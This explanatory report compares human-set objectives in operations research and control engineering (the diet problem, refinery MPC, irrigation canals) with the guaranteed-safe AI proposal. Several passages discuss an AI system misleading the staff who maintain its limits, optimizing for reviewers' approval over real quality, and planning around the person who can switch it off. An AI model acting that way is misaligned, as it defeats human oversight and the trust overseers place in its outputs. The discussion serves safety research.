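# Human-set objectives and machine optimization in control engineering and operations research

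## Objectives, models and solvers, and the guaranteed-safe AI proposal

Control engineers design systems, such as thermostats and autopilots, that make machines and industrial processes behave as people want. Operations research applies mathematics to decisions about scarce resources, such as which crew flies which route or how much of each product a factory should make. In both fields, people choose a quantity to maximize or minimize and set the limits that any answer must respect. A computer then uses a mathematical model of the plant, fleet or market to search for the best action.

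In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed a comparable split for AI systems far more capable than an autopilot. In their proposal, called guaranteed-safe AI, people would decide on a formal statement of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a separate program would check an AI system's behavior against it. They describe controller design as a field where part of this work is already routine. How much that should encourage them depends on what happened in actual cases: who set the objective, which people the model included, what went wrong and who corrected it.

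### The diet problem

One of the oldest optimization problems is also among the simplest. In the 1930s and 1940s the US Army wanted to feed soldiers in the field as cheaply as a healthy diet allowed. The NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, a teaching page on optimization, shrinks the question to three foods. A serving of corn costs 18 cents and supplies 107 units of vitamin A and 72 calories. Milk costs 23 cents for 500 units and 121 calories, and wheat bread 5 cents for 65 calories and no vitamin A. With c, m and b for the daily servings of corn, milk and bread, the task is:

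- minimize 0.18c + 0.23m + 0.05b (cost in dollars)
- subject to 2,000 ≤ 72c + 121m + 65b ≤ 2,250 (calories)
- 5,000 ≤ 107c + 500m ≤ 50,000 (vitamin A)
- 0 ≤ c, m, b ≤ 10 (servings of each food)

The top line is the *objective*, the quantity to make as small as possible. The lines beneath it are *constraints*, all of them hard, meaning that no answer may break them. To make the calorie floor soft, one would replace it with a penalty in the objective for every missing calorie. The coefficients in the calorie and vitamin lines make up the *plant model*, the mathematical description of how the controlled system responds to actions. Here the system is a person's daily intake and the action is serving food. The *solver* is the algorithm that searches for the best answer. Every expression above is a weighted sum, so the problem is a linear program and can be solved by the simplex method, which the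 American mathematician George Dantzig had devised by 1947.

This problem is small enough to solve by hand. Bread is the cheapest source of calories, so the diet includes the maximum of ten servings. Milk is the next cheapest, and ten servings of it, also the maximum, bring the total to 1,860 calories and exactly 5,000 units of vitamin A. The remaining 140 calories come from 1.94 servings of corn, and the whole diet costs $3.15.

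A solver also reports what each limit costs. If the cook allows up to eleven servings each of milk and bread instead of ten, corn drops out of the menu and the bill falls to $2.99. Without the serving limits, the cheapest menu is ten servings of milk and about twelve of bread, for $2.91. The limits stand in for an eater's dislike of living on milk and bread, which the objective leaves out; nutrition science doesn't dictate the number ten. Because the solver puts a price on the limits, the person who set them can decide whether the variety is worth 24 cents a day.

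*The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) recounts the history of the full-sized problem. During the war, the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest adequate diet. He knew of no method that would find it, so he invented a shortcut, which gave him a diet costing $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. In the autumn of 1947, Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards applied the new simplex method to Stigler's data. The system had nine equations in 77 unknowns, and nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to solve it. The optimum was $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's figure. Stigler acknowledged the weakness of his plant model. He noted that the vitamin C in an apple ranges from 2.0 to 20.8 units per 100 grams depending on the variety, and that it also depends on whether the apple is fresh or has spent six months in a barrel.

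Dantzig then tried the method on himself. In the early 1950s, while he was working at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to have a computer plan his meals. He capped his intake at 1,500 calories a day. Since he had no interest in saving money, he replaced cost as the objective with the feeling of being full, which he measured as the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it. Data on more than 500 foods went into RAND's IBM 701 on punched cards. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought he was crazy, saying that people in their line of work solved models to make schedules "for others to follow, not for ourselves."

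The first menu was odd but edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's source had listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so his formula counted all of its weight toward fullness. He decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it. The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water at breakfast, spat out the brine, and called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig limited the cubes to three a day, and he claimed that this was how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming. The solver then returned a menu with two pounds of bran a day. His wife Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls. With bran capped, the solver returned two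 pounds of blackstrap molasses, which has a similar nutritional content. Anne then lost patience and put him on her own diet, which used a few good ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

This is a comic memoir written almost forty years after the event, so its details should not be relied on. It is still useful because it shows different kinds of fault in how a problem is specified. The solver made no error, and every menu was optimal for the problem as Dantzig had stated it. The vinegar came from a wrong number in the plant model. The bouillon came from a missing constraint. The doctor's answer explains that the nutritional requirements had been written for readers with common sense, which was not part of the input to the IBM 701. The molasses appeared because Dantzig had fixed only a symptom. He limited one heavy, dry food but still counted dry weight as fullness, so the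 solution moved to the nearest substitute.

Dantzig avoided harm through *feedback*, which means measuring what happened and using the measurement to correct the next decision. A linear program that runs once has no feedback, so Dantzig supplied it by hand, tasting the result, changing the model and running it again the next day. He also tasted four cubes before anyone served him 200, and four were enough to reveal the fault.

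### Where the people stand

Between them, George and Anne Dantzig held every role that a person can have around an optimizer. George was the *principal*, who sets the objective and the constraints. He was also one of the *affected people*, whose behavior or welfare the decisions change. Anne was first the *executor*, who carries out the system's advice, and she telephoned at five in the afternoon to ask what she should cook. Once the bran appeared, she became the *operator*, who supervises the running system and can change its limits or switch it off, and she eventually switched it off. In industry, different people usually hold these roles, often in different organizations, which is the point of Fulkerson's remark.

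Samad (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems*, sorts the field into four templates, in which people are part of the plant, act as part of the controller, share control with a machine, or take part in loops with many agents. Such templates describe a person's place in the loop while it runs. What the person can do to the system matters more for judging an AI safety proposal, and a principal who set the objective years ago and has since changed jobs may not be in the loop at all.

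A solver can model the people who carry out its instructions, even if it does not model its operators. Many irrigation canals have no automatic equipment, because anything left unattended beside the water is liable to theft or damage. In *Predictive control of irrigation canals considering well-being of operators*, Ranjbar, Sadowska and colleagues (2023) designed a controller for such a canal and tested it in simulation on a numerical model of the West-M canal in Arizona. Workers drive from site to site, taking measurements at each one and sending them to the controller. The controller then sends back the adjustment to make, when to make it, the next site, the route and the average speed. The paper calls these workers operators, but this report calls them executors because they carry out instructions.

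A standard type of equation describes the canal, dx/dt = Ax + B_u·u + B_d·d + w. The state of the canal, x, changes according to its present value, the workers' adjustments u, known outside influences d and unpredictable noise w. This is a plant model of a system that changes over time, unlike the fixed one in the diet table, and the controller can make a new plan after each measurement. The controller minimizes a weighted sum of four terms, which cover the control of the water, the time since anyone last visited each site, the energy spent on driving and the burden on the workers. That burden is also described mathematically, by travel time, waiting time, a stress score between 0 and 1 for each route, and a penalty for sharing the work unevenly. Ranjbar and colleagues assume that every worker finds a given road equally stressful and that measurements and instructions pass back and forth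 without delay.

This model therefore represents people in fairly fine detail, but its cost terms do not describe the engineer who chose the weights or a supervisor who might change them. The claim that "the solver does not model its operators" can only be about principals and operators, since engineers model executors and affected people whenever the job requires it.

In that narrower form the claim matters for safety. If a solver's equations contain no variable for the person who can tighten a limit or cut the power, the solver cannot compute a plan that works by influencing that person. The simplex method could return only a list of food quantities, so it could not return a plan to keep Anne from learning about the bran. This protection comes from what the search covers and does not depend on the solver having good intentions. It can weaken, though, if someone models the supervisor for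 an unrelated reason. Anne was both cook and supervisor, so a model of her habits, which somebody might add just to get supper on the table by six, would also have modeled the person who was about to end the experiment.

Engineers often left people out of their models because they lacked the means to include them, not necessarily as a precaution. In *New Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control*, Munir, Stankovic and colleagues named three main challenges for feedback control with people in the loop. One was to derive models of human behavior. The one they ranked as most important was to work out how to incorporate such models into the formal methods of feedback control.

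### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) made the proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper that brings several existing research agendas together under one name. It argues for a line of research and reports no finished system. The seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They object to current practice because tests can find unsafe behavior but cannot establish that none remains. They point out that OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. For systems that could do great harm, they want a numerical case for safety whose assumptions outsiders can dispute, as regulators already expect for aircraft and nuclear plants.

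The proposal defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce: a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, overstating the range of possibilities where feasible. The specification must encode how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative assurance that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

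The world model serves the same purpose as Dantzig's nutrient table. It predicts what would happen in the world if the AI system produced a given output. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that is machine-learned from data and that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally proven to be faithful simplifications of physical law rank above those. A single system may mix levels, for example by modeling its own sensors rigorously and the society around it much more loosely.

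A safety specification is closer to a constraint than to an objective. It can be a rule in formal logic or an upper limit on the probability of some harm. The guaranteed-safe AI proposal requires that it be possible to satisfy the specification completely, because doing so relieves the pressure to optimize. Dantzig's fullness score could never be fully satisfied, since another gallon of vinegar always raised it.

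In the diet problem, the simplex method finds the answer and respects the constraints in a single operation, whereas in guaranteed-safe AI one system finds the answer and another, the verifier, checks it. Dalrymple and colleagues take no position on how developers build the AI system, which may be quite uninterpretable as long as the verifier can show that the system or its output meets the specification. The strongest verifiers on their scale produce a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for a person to read. The hope is that checking will be easier than finding, as in mathematics, where a proof may be very hard to find but a program of a few hundred lines can check it. ARIA, a British public research agency, is funding such tools, although Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, no longer counts on timely international agreement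 to put verifiers between powerful AI and the world.

The verifier's proof applies only to the world model, and the paper gives a formula for the uncertainty that remains. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system stays safe for n steps in the model, then one should believe that it stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step, over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent, so even a flawless proof can give poor assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore reintroduce feedback. They suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, switching to a trustworthy backup when such signs appear, and limiting how long a system may run before it is verified again.

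The guaranteed-safe AI paper cites engineers' experience with specifications. It states that writing them is "routine in automated controller design," and its examples include guarantees that a robot will avoid collisions, guarantees that a controller will keep a drone or another physical system inside a safe region, and the verification of medical device software. It concedes that the task gets harder as the setting becomes more open-ended. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a very detailed account of the world in which somebody acts on the advice, a difficulty that I-beams and drones do not raise. Even when a specification is routine to write, it may still be the wrong one, as when Dantzig thought hard about the coefficients of his diet model and it still prescribed 200 bouillon cubes.

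Dalrymple and colleagues expect that in many cases the world model will have to include human behavior, and they doubt that anyone can build a model of a person that is both highly accurate and open to inspection. A model that good, they say, would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose using *nondeterminism* in the computer science sense instead. A nondeterministic model lists the things a person might do without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every one.

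An invented example shows the difference between probabilistic and nondeterministic models. Suppose that 99 in 100 pedestrians stay on the curb and one steps into the road, and that a car that does not slow down hits half of those who step out. The specification allows a 1 percent chance of a collision per pedestrian. Under the probabilistic model, the chance of a collision is averaged over what pedestrians do, which gives 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 percent, so the car passes. Under the nondeterministic model, the limit must hold both for staying and for stepping out. The chance of a collision is 50 percent for stepping out, so the car fails and has to slow down. In symbols, the car passes the probabilistic test if the sum over behaviors h of p(h)·P(harm | h) is at most δ, and it passes the nondeterministic test if P(harm | h) is at most δ for every h in the set H.

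A nondeterministic model doesn't require anyone to predict what people will do, but guaranteeing safety this way can require a lot of caution. In the example of Stigler's apples, a planner who must guarantee enough vitamin C whichever variety turns up has to assume 2.0 units per 100 grams, and so buys more than ten times the apples that the best variety would require. If H, the set of human actions the model allows for, is too broad, no useful action passes the test, and if it is too narrow, the guarantee no longer holds once somebody does something outside the set. The paper mentions that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. The model covers that change only if its builders included aggressive driving in H beforehand.

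Most of the people in the paper's examples are those the AI system affects. Its world model for a self-driving car, for instance, contains formal models of humans "and their preferences and objectives," probably with probabilities attached and partly learned from data. But an AI system's ability to mislead the staff who maintain its limits also affects safety, so a world model that left those staff out would fail the paper's condition that it cover all relevant effects. Including them departs from the engineering practice that the proposal is meant to extend. The diet program avoided one kind of problem because its equations left out the person who could switch it off, whereas a verifier for an advanced AI system may need to take that person into account.

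Some researchers would prefer highly capable optimizers to have no models of people at all. Kumar and Garrabrant made the case in a 2019 post, *Thoughts on Human Models*, using the example of an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers test it on made-up cities, and the designs look good. If the system has learned only about transit, this is decent evidence that the designs are good. If it has also learned what people approve of, the evidence is weaker, because the optimization may have favored the reviewers' approval over the quality of the network, and the audit is no longer independent of what it audits. Leaving out models of people does not remove this problem entirely, since developers who reject strange designs and rerun a corrected system are still selecting for designs that get past them, but Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker.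 They also worry about bugs. A system with an accurate psychological model of people is close in design to one that manipulates them, and an error as small as a flipped sign does more damage in an objective about human preferences than in one about puzzles. A detailed enough simulation of a person might even be capable of suffering. They do not present the case as decisive, because it is hard to specify a good transit network without describing its passengers. Human oversight also makes models of people harder to avoid, because a system that people watch and correct will tend to pick up information about them.

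A nondeterministic world model partly addresses this worry because it lists what a reviewer might do without describing what would persuade her. But the verifier is what uses this list, and the AI system whose outputs it checks may have learned far more. Dantzig's program used a single table of foods, and he could look up every entry. An AI system trained on human writing has its own model, and Kumar and Garrabrant judged training on human text and video significantly more likely to produce models of people than training in a computer-generated environment.

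## Model predictive control in oil refineries

Dantzig ran his feedback loop by hand, once a day, but an oil refinery has dozens of flows, temperatures and pressures that affect one another within minutes. Since the 1970s, refiners have used computers to run the loop, with a method called model predictive control (MPC). An MPC program uses a model of the plant to predict how a unit will respond to adjustments over the next stretch of time. It computes the best sequence of adjustments, sends only the first to the plant, measures the result and plans again. Much of the trouble with MPC arises because the planner who knows the prices, the engineer who builds the model and the operator on the night shift may hardly know one another.

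### How the method reached the plant

The idea of model predictive control is older than its use in industry. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, quote a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus that describes measuring the state of the process, computing a plan very rapidly, using its first portion for a short time, and then measuring again. Control theorists of the 1960s also had a well-developed optimal controller, the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, which grew out of Rudolf Kalman's work. Aerospace engineers quickly adopted it, but few refiners did.

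Refineries made little use of LQG theory partly because it generally left out operating limits, and a refinery makes its money running close to them. Models were also expensive. Engineers can afford to derive an aircraft's equations from physics, but each process unit is a one-off whose behavior changes as its catalyst ages. Qin and Badgwell suspect that culture mattered more than either reason, because the technicians and control engineers in the plants had never encountered the theory or thought it impractical.

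Industry developed its own method, model predictive control. Engineers at Shell Oil put their first application into service in 1973. Jacques Richalet and colleagues in France published the first description of working applications in 1976, using software they called IDCOM (Identification and Command). They had used it on a power plant's steam generator, on a plant making PVC, and on the main distillation column of a fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline. They reported that it increased earnings from the cracking unit's column by $150,000 a year by raising the flow of the light product, and saved $220,000 a year in energy on two columns at the PVC plant. Cutler and Ramaker presented Shell's method, dynamic matrix control, in 1979. It had no systematic way to keep the process within limits until 1983, when Shell engineers rewrote the calculation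 as a quadratic program, an optimization with a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

MPC is the middle layer in a hierarchy of controllers. In the arrangement Qin and Badgwell describe, a plant-wide optimizer computes the best steady settings for every unit about once a day, and a local optimizer refines them for one unit about once an hour. The MPC program runs every minute and moves the unit from one steady state to the next. Beneath it, simple controllers act every second, each holding one flow, pressure, temperature or level at the value set by the layer above, usually by opening or closing a valve. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues explain in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* that commercial packages for refineries also put a small economic optimizer inside the MPC program. At every run, a linear program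 first finds the most profitable steady state within the limits, and a second calculation then determines how to reach it.

Richalet's group made an economic argument for this stack that engineers still repeat. A steadier temperature is profitable mainly because it allows the target to be set closer to the limit. Suppose a reactor must not exceed 500 degrees and its temperature swings by 10 degrees either way. The target can then be no higher than 490. If better control cuts the swing to 2 degrees, the target can rise to 498, and the profit comes from running the reactor 8 degrees hotter.

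### The model, the objective and the people who set them

Dynamic matrix control describes the plant by its *step response*. An engineer raises one input, such as a steam flow, by one unit and records how an output, such as a temperature, changes over the following intervals until it levels off. The recorded values s₁, s₂, …, s_N are the model. Since the model is linear, the effect of many adjustments is the sum of the effects of each, and the predicted output j intervals ahead is

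ŷ(k+j) = s₁Δu(k+j−1) + s₂Δu(k+j−2) + … + s_{N−1}Δu(k+j−N+1) + s_N u(k+j−N)

where u is the input, Δu is a change in it, and N is the number of intervals after which an old change has had its full effect. A plant with several inputs and outputs has one such list for each pair that interacts. The controller then chooses the future changes in the input to

- minimize q Σ(ŷ(k+j) − r)² + λ Σ(Δu(k+j))²
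- subject to u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max and y_min ≤ ŷ ≤ y_max

The first sum penalizes distance from the target r, and the second penalizes moving the input. A larger λ makes the controller change the input more gradually and makes it less sensitive to errors in the model.

Several people supply these numbers. Control engineers obtain the step responses by changing the running plant's inputs and fitting a model to the data. In *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues describe such a test at a Saudi Aramco refinery, where the software moved seven inputs in small steps for about four days. The engineers also choose the weights q and λ, largely by trial and error. On a plant with one input and one output, Forbes and colleagues had to change λ by a factor of ten each time to see a different response, and the plausible range still ran from 10 to 1,000. They say even an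 expert can struggle to choose the weights for a plant with dozens of inputs.

Prices and targets come from elsewhere in the company. The consultant Mark Darby told McMillan and Weiner (2013), in *Model Predictive Control*, that whoever sets up a controller must first find out how the planning and scheduling staff set their targets. Those staff may or may not want to maximize feed, and in winter they may want diesel instead of gasoline. The engineer uses their answers to set a cost for each input, which should equal the change in plant profit when that input moves by one unit.

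Engineers set the limits when they design the controller, and on most sites operators can then change them from the control panel, shift by shift. Someone also has to decide what happens when the controller cannot meet every limit, for instance because a valve is already fully open. Making every limit soft works poorly because the controller then violates all of them slightly. Later products let engineers rank the limits instead. In the systems that Elnawawi and colleagues describe, limits on inputs are hard, and limits on outputs are soft and ranked. If no solution exists, the program drops the least important output limit and tries again until it finds one. The guaranteed-safe AI proposal calls for a specification that can always be met in full. Refinery engineers do not count on having one, and they specify in advance which limits to drop first.

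Prett and García of Shell wrote in 1988, in a passage that Qin and Badgwell quote, that combining several aims in a single objective "does not allow the designer to reflect the true performance requirements." To weight the aims, the designer has to decide how many degrees of temperature error are equivalent to one sudden valve movement, and no one in the plant has a figure for that.

### A worked example

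A plant with one input and one output is enough to show the loop at work. Let the output follow y(k+1) = 0.5y(k) + u(k), so that half of the present output carries over and the input adds to it. After a step of one unit in the input, the output goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on toward 2, and those numbers are the step response. The plant starts at y = 0 and u = 0. The target is 8, and so is the upper limit. The controller plans a single step ahead, where a real one would look much further, and minimizes

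(y(k+1) − 8)² + (u(k) − u(k−1))²

At the first step y(1) equals u(0), and (u − 8)² + u² is smallest at u = 4, halfway between the 8 that would reach the target and the 0 that would avoid changing the input. The controller sends 4, and the output rises to 4. Half of that carries over, so an input of 6 would now reach the target, and the controller chooses 5, halfway between 6 and the previous 4. The output rises to 7. At the third step the same calculation gives an input of 4.75, which would raise the output to 8.25. That would exceed the limit, so the controller sends 4.5 and the output reaches 8. At the fourth step the compromise would again exceed the limit, so the controller lowers the input to 4, and the output stays at 8 from then on.

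Suppose the real plant responds 10 percent more strongly than the model predicts, so it follows y(k+1) = 0.5y(k) + 1.1u(k). The table gives the input and the resulting output at each step.

| Step | Model exact | Real gain 1.1, no correction | Real gain 1.1, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 → 4.00 | 4.00 → 4.40 | 4.00 → 4.40 |
| 2 | 5.00 → 7.00 | 4.90 → 7.59 | 4.70 → 7.37 |
| 3 | 4.50 → 8.00 | 4.21 → 8.42 | 3.85 → 7.91 |
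| 4 | 4.00 → 8.00 | 3.79 → 8.38 | 3.66 → 7.98 |
| Settles at | 4.00 → 8.00 | 3.81 → 8.38 | 3.64 → 8.00 |

Without correction, the output settles at about 8.38, above a limit that the controller treats as hard. The controller does use feedback, since it starts each plan from a fresh measurement, but it always predicts an output of exactly 8 and the plant always exceeds that prediction by the same amount. A proof that the controller respects its limit in the model would not reveal this violation.

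The controller usually corrects for this by comparing each measurement with what the model alone had predicted and adding the difference to its next prediction. After the first step, the plant is at 4.4 and the model had predicted 4, so the controller adds 0.4 to its next prediction. The plant then settles at 8, but until it does, and while the limit binds, its output differs from 8 by a tenth of the latest change in the input. Here the input is falling, so the plant approaches 8 from below, but a rising input would take it slightly above 8.

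Darby told McMillan and Weiner that engineers can plot this correction over time to judge how accurate the model still is. The guaranteed-safe AI paper proposes the same kind of monitoring, which can take little effort when, as in refineries, every prediction is compared with a measurement a minute later.

### Why the best plan sits at the limits

In the example the target happened to equal the limit, but in a refinery the economic optimizer sets it there. Profit in a linear program changes at the same rate everywhere, so if one more barrel of feed raises profit, the next barrel raises it by the same amount, until the plant reaches a limit. The optimum therefore lies at a corner where several limits meet, as it did in the diet problem. Elnawawi and colleagues note that a human operator cannot easily hold a plant against five or ten limits at once and leaves a margin. MPC is worth using because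 it removes most of that margin.

The margin also protected against bad data. A plant run at a corner of the feasible region operates exactly at the limits that define the corner, so a data error in the wrong direction causes it to violate them.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, measured how badly optimal solutions can violate constraints when the data are slightly wrong. They used a commercial solver's optimal solutions to 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection for testing solvers. They assumed that coefficients such as −8.598819 came from measurements or forecasts and were therefore slightly wrong, while round numbers and the equality constraints were exact. They then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01 percent and checked whether the original solutions still met the constraints.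 According to *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009), the solutions to 13 of the 90 problems violated at least one constraint by more than 50 percent of the required value, and 6 of those 13 did so by more than 100 percent. The largest violation, in a problem called PILOT4, was 210,000 percent.

One constraint of PILOT4 shows how a small change in the coefficients can have a large effect. It requires a sum to be at least 23.4. At the optimal solution, a single term with an exact coefficient contributes about +104,958 and the uncertain terms together contribute about −104,935, which leaves only the small remainder required. If the uncertain coefficients are each wrong by 0.1 percent in the direction that lowers the sum, it falls by about 105, or four and a half times the required value. Ben-Tal and colleagues found that even with independent random errors of up to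 0.1 percent, the solution violated this constraint half the time, and in 18 percent of trials it did so by more than one and a half times the required value.

These were single calculations, and nobody measured the outcomes. Of the 90 problems, 77 had no violation above 50 percent. Sensors in a refinery detect a drifting temperature within minutes, so the test is more relevant to plans that people carry out before they can check them.

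The remedy Ben-Tal and Nemirovski advocate is *robust optimization*, which requires a solution to satisfy the constraints for every set of data within a stated range. The nondeterministic models in the guaranteed-safe AI proposal apply the same idea to human behavior instead of coefficients. The amount by which this protection worsens the objective varies. Protecting the NETLIB problems against errors of 0.1 percent worsened it by less than 1 percent in every case, but the loss was much larger for an antenna design in *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002). The ordinary optimum had a calculated sensitivity of 0.018 in unwanted directions, but when the 40 components were off by up to 0.1 percent, the sensitivity rose to between 97 and 536. A robust design stayed at about 0.065, more than three times the value calculated for the ordinary optimum.

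Refineries have adopted little of this. Of the MPC products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed around 2000, only one automatically computed its tuning for the worst case within a stated model error. By 2015 the software that fits models to plant data also estimated the models' uncertainty, but Forbes and colleagues reported that the controllers made no explicit use of these estimates. Engineers who distrust a model make the controller less aggressive or remove the model, and operators who distrust the controller tighten a limit. These adjustments also provide a margin for error, but nobody has calculated its size or cost.

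### Right predictions and a wrong optimum

Correcting the predictions brought the plant in the example to its target. It would not have shown that the target was wrong.

Adding prices to the same plant shows why. Once the plant settles, its output is twice the input in the model but 2.2 times the input in reality. Suppose that each unit of output earns $1.00, each unit of input costs $2.10, and the output must stay between 4 and 8. In the model, one more unit of input earns $2.00, a net loss of 10 cents, so the economic optimizer cuts the input until the output reaches the lower limit of 4. In the real plant, that unit earns $2.20, a net gain of 10 cents, so the best output is 8. The plant makes 18 cents per period when it could make 36.

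Feedback does not reveal this error. The correction adds a constant to the predicted output so that it matches the measurement at 4, but a constant cannot change the slope, which determines whether raising the input increases or reduces profit. An engineer looking at the control screen would see accurate predictions and satisfied limits. To discover the mistake, someone has to change the input and see what the plant earns. A wrong price can do the same harm even when the model is perfect. If the output is twice the input and the input costs $1.90, but somebody has entered $2.10, the plant again sits at 4 when it should be at 8. The refinery's sensors cannot reveal this error because none of them measures the price.

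Darby considers it critical to get the economics right, because otherwise the controller pushes the plant against the wrong limits. He advises investigating whenever a plant starts running against unfamiliar limits. The cause may be an incorrect limit, a faulty instrument, or a real change in the process.

Some newer methods search for the optimum on the plant itself. Online feedback optimization changes the inputs in small steps that should improve the objective, using measured outputs instead of a full model. Zagorowska, Ortmann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Tuning of Online Feedback Optimization for Process Control Applications*, made the method easier to tune, so that operators would need to set only a few numbers, such as how far the inputs may move at a time. On one small test problem, their version reached the optimum in 5 iterations, compared with 82 for a fixed setting. They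 also tried it on a simulated oil field in which five wells share a limited supply of injected gas. All their results come from simulation. The method still requires information on how strongly each output responds to each input, which is the information that was wrong in the example above, and people still have to specify what counts as profit.

### Clamped limits and the off switch

In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant with decades of experience in industrial control, describes a refinery that called him in to look at its fluid catalytic cracking unit. Several MPC controllers ran the reactor, the regenerator that cleans the catalyst, and a series of distillation columns, with an optimizer above them all. The optimizer had been off for quite a while. Boder found that nearly every controller beneath it could hardly change anything, because over time the operators had *clamped* most of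 the flows, temperatures and pressures by setting their low and high limits very close together. They had done the same to many of the outputs, so the optimizer had no freedom left to optimize.

Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers, in petrochemical plants as well as refineries. He sells a service to fix it, and his article contains no counts, but other practitioners report the same problem. Darby also warned of limits set too narrowly. Elnawawi and colleagues, one of whom works at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia, cite earlier research on how it happens. An operator tightens a limit for a good reason, perhaps because an instrument is faulty. The fault may last for days or weeks, and by the time somebody repairs it, nobody remembers to restore the limit.

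A clamped limit can also reverse the direction in which the controller moves an input. Elnawawi and colleagues show this in a small system with two inputs, where one extra clamped limit moves the optimum to the other side of the starting point and the controller lowers an input it would otherwise have raised. In a plant this could mean cutting the feed or using more steam. The controller then appears to the operator to be malfunctioning, although it has found the correct optimum for the limits the operators entered. The cause is hard to trace because a plant's controller can have many variables. The one for the cracking unit at Burnaby has 44 inputs, including some measured disturbances that it cannot adjust, and 64 outputs. An operator who can't explain an odd move may well tighten another limit or turn the controller off.

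Other faults begin with the engineers. Boder lists constraints that were left out of the controller, either because the designers never asked the operators what they watch or because the constraint became important later. He advises designers to sit with several shift operators during the design and have them explain how they run the unit by hand. Models can also become inaccurate, for instance when the unit runs at a different feed rate from the one at which engineers tested it. When one part of a large controller works badly, operators tend to switch off the whole controller.

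Operators sometimes think the controller is wrong when it is acting correctly. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a paper machine on which two steam pressures control the moisture of the sheet at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and one steam pressure reaches its maximum. Two separate controllers would bring the first moisture back to target and leave the second far off. MPC lets the first fall below its target so that the second can come closer to its own. An operator used to separate controllers sees this as an overreaction. Forbes and colleagues say that some operators switch the controller off whenever they do not understand it and may leave it off for the rest of the shift, while others give it all responsibility and blame it for every later problem. Three of the four authors work for a vendor or an oil company. In the experience of those at Saudi Aramco,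 plants make clearly better use of MPC where operators have had basic training and talk regularly with the engineers.

Companies disagree about how much operators should be able to change. Most plants, according to Boder, let them change the limits and remove less important variables. A few lock most limits and leave operators little more than the on/off switch. Operators can switch the controller off under either approach. They do so when a locked controller performs badly, which brings an engineer to the control room. With unlocked limits, they can instead set the limits so tightly that the controller runs for months doing nothing useful. Darby saw a tendency toward locking in 2013. Locking, however, prevents operators from adding what they know about the unit that day.

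Figures on how often controllers run can obscure these problems. Darby told McMillan and Weiner that many MPC systems are in service more than 90 percent of the time, but he wanted to know how many inputs were stuck at their limits, since those inputs earn nothing. A controller with every input stuck could still be in service 100 percent of the time. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2010 Japanese survey in which 33 percent of MPC users named dealing with deteriorating performance as a major problem. They also report that Saudi Aramco had more than 100 MPC systems at 20 facilities by 2015. A small central group of specialists oversaw them, while engineers at each site checked daily or weekly whether the controllers were on and which variables had reached their limits. These numbers are more than a decade old and come from people who build or run such systems, but they suggest that an MPC system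 needs continuing attention from people who understand it. Forbes and colleagues say that such people are scarce.

The controller's equations do not include the operator. A new limit enters the solver only as a changed number, and every plan is calculated on the assumption that the controller will stay on. The protection described earlier therefore applies here, and the controller does not resist the constraints people set, even foolish ones.

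### Writing operators' preferences into the objective

If operators override a controller because they dislike how it moves the plant, one answer is to include their preferences in the objective. Koo, Abraham and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing operator's risk averseness in model predictive control*, tried this outside the refinery, for flood control at the Daecheong reservoir in South Korea. Koo drew on his experience in reservoir operation to write down what operators want during a flood but rarely find in their manuals. They want to release as little water as possible through the spillway gates. They dislike large jumps in the outflow, because agencies downstream have to plan around it, and for the same reason they dislike revising an announced schedule. Once the gates are open, they prefer to leave them open until the flood is clearly ending. They also keep the water below a level that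 depends on how much risk they are willing to take.

Each preference becomes a penalty term. The penalty for changing the announced schedule, for example, is the sum of |O_new(t) − O_old(t)| over the coming hours, where O is the planned outflow. The nearest hours are weighted most heavily. Koo and colleagues assume that the relative importance of these terms shifts during a flood, so their program recalculates the weights as conditions change. In simulations of historical floods, it outperformed MPC with fixed weights. That result depends on the researchers' account of what operators prefer, and a trial with operators at the controls would be a stronger test.

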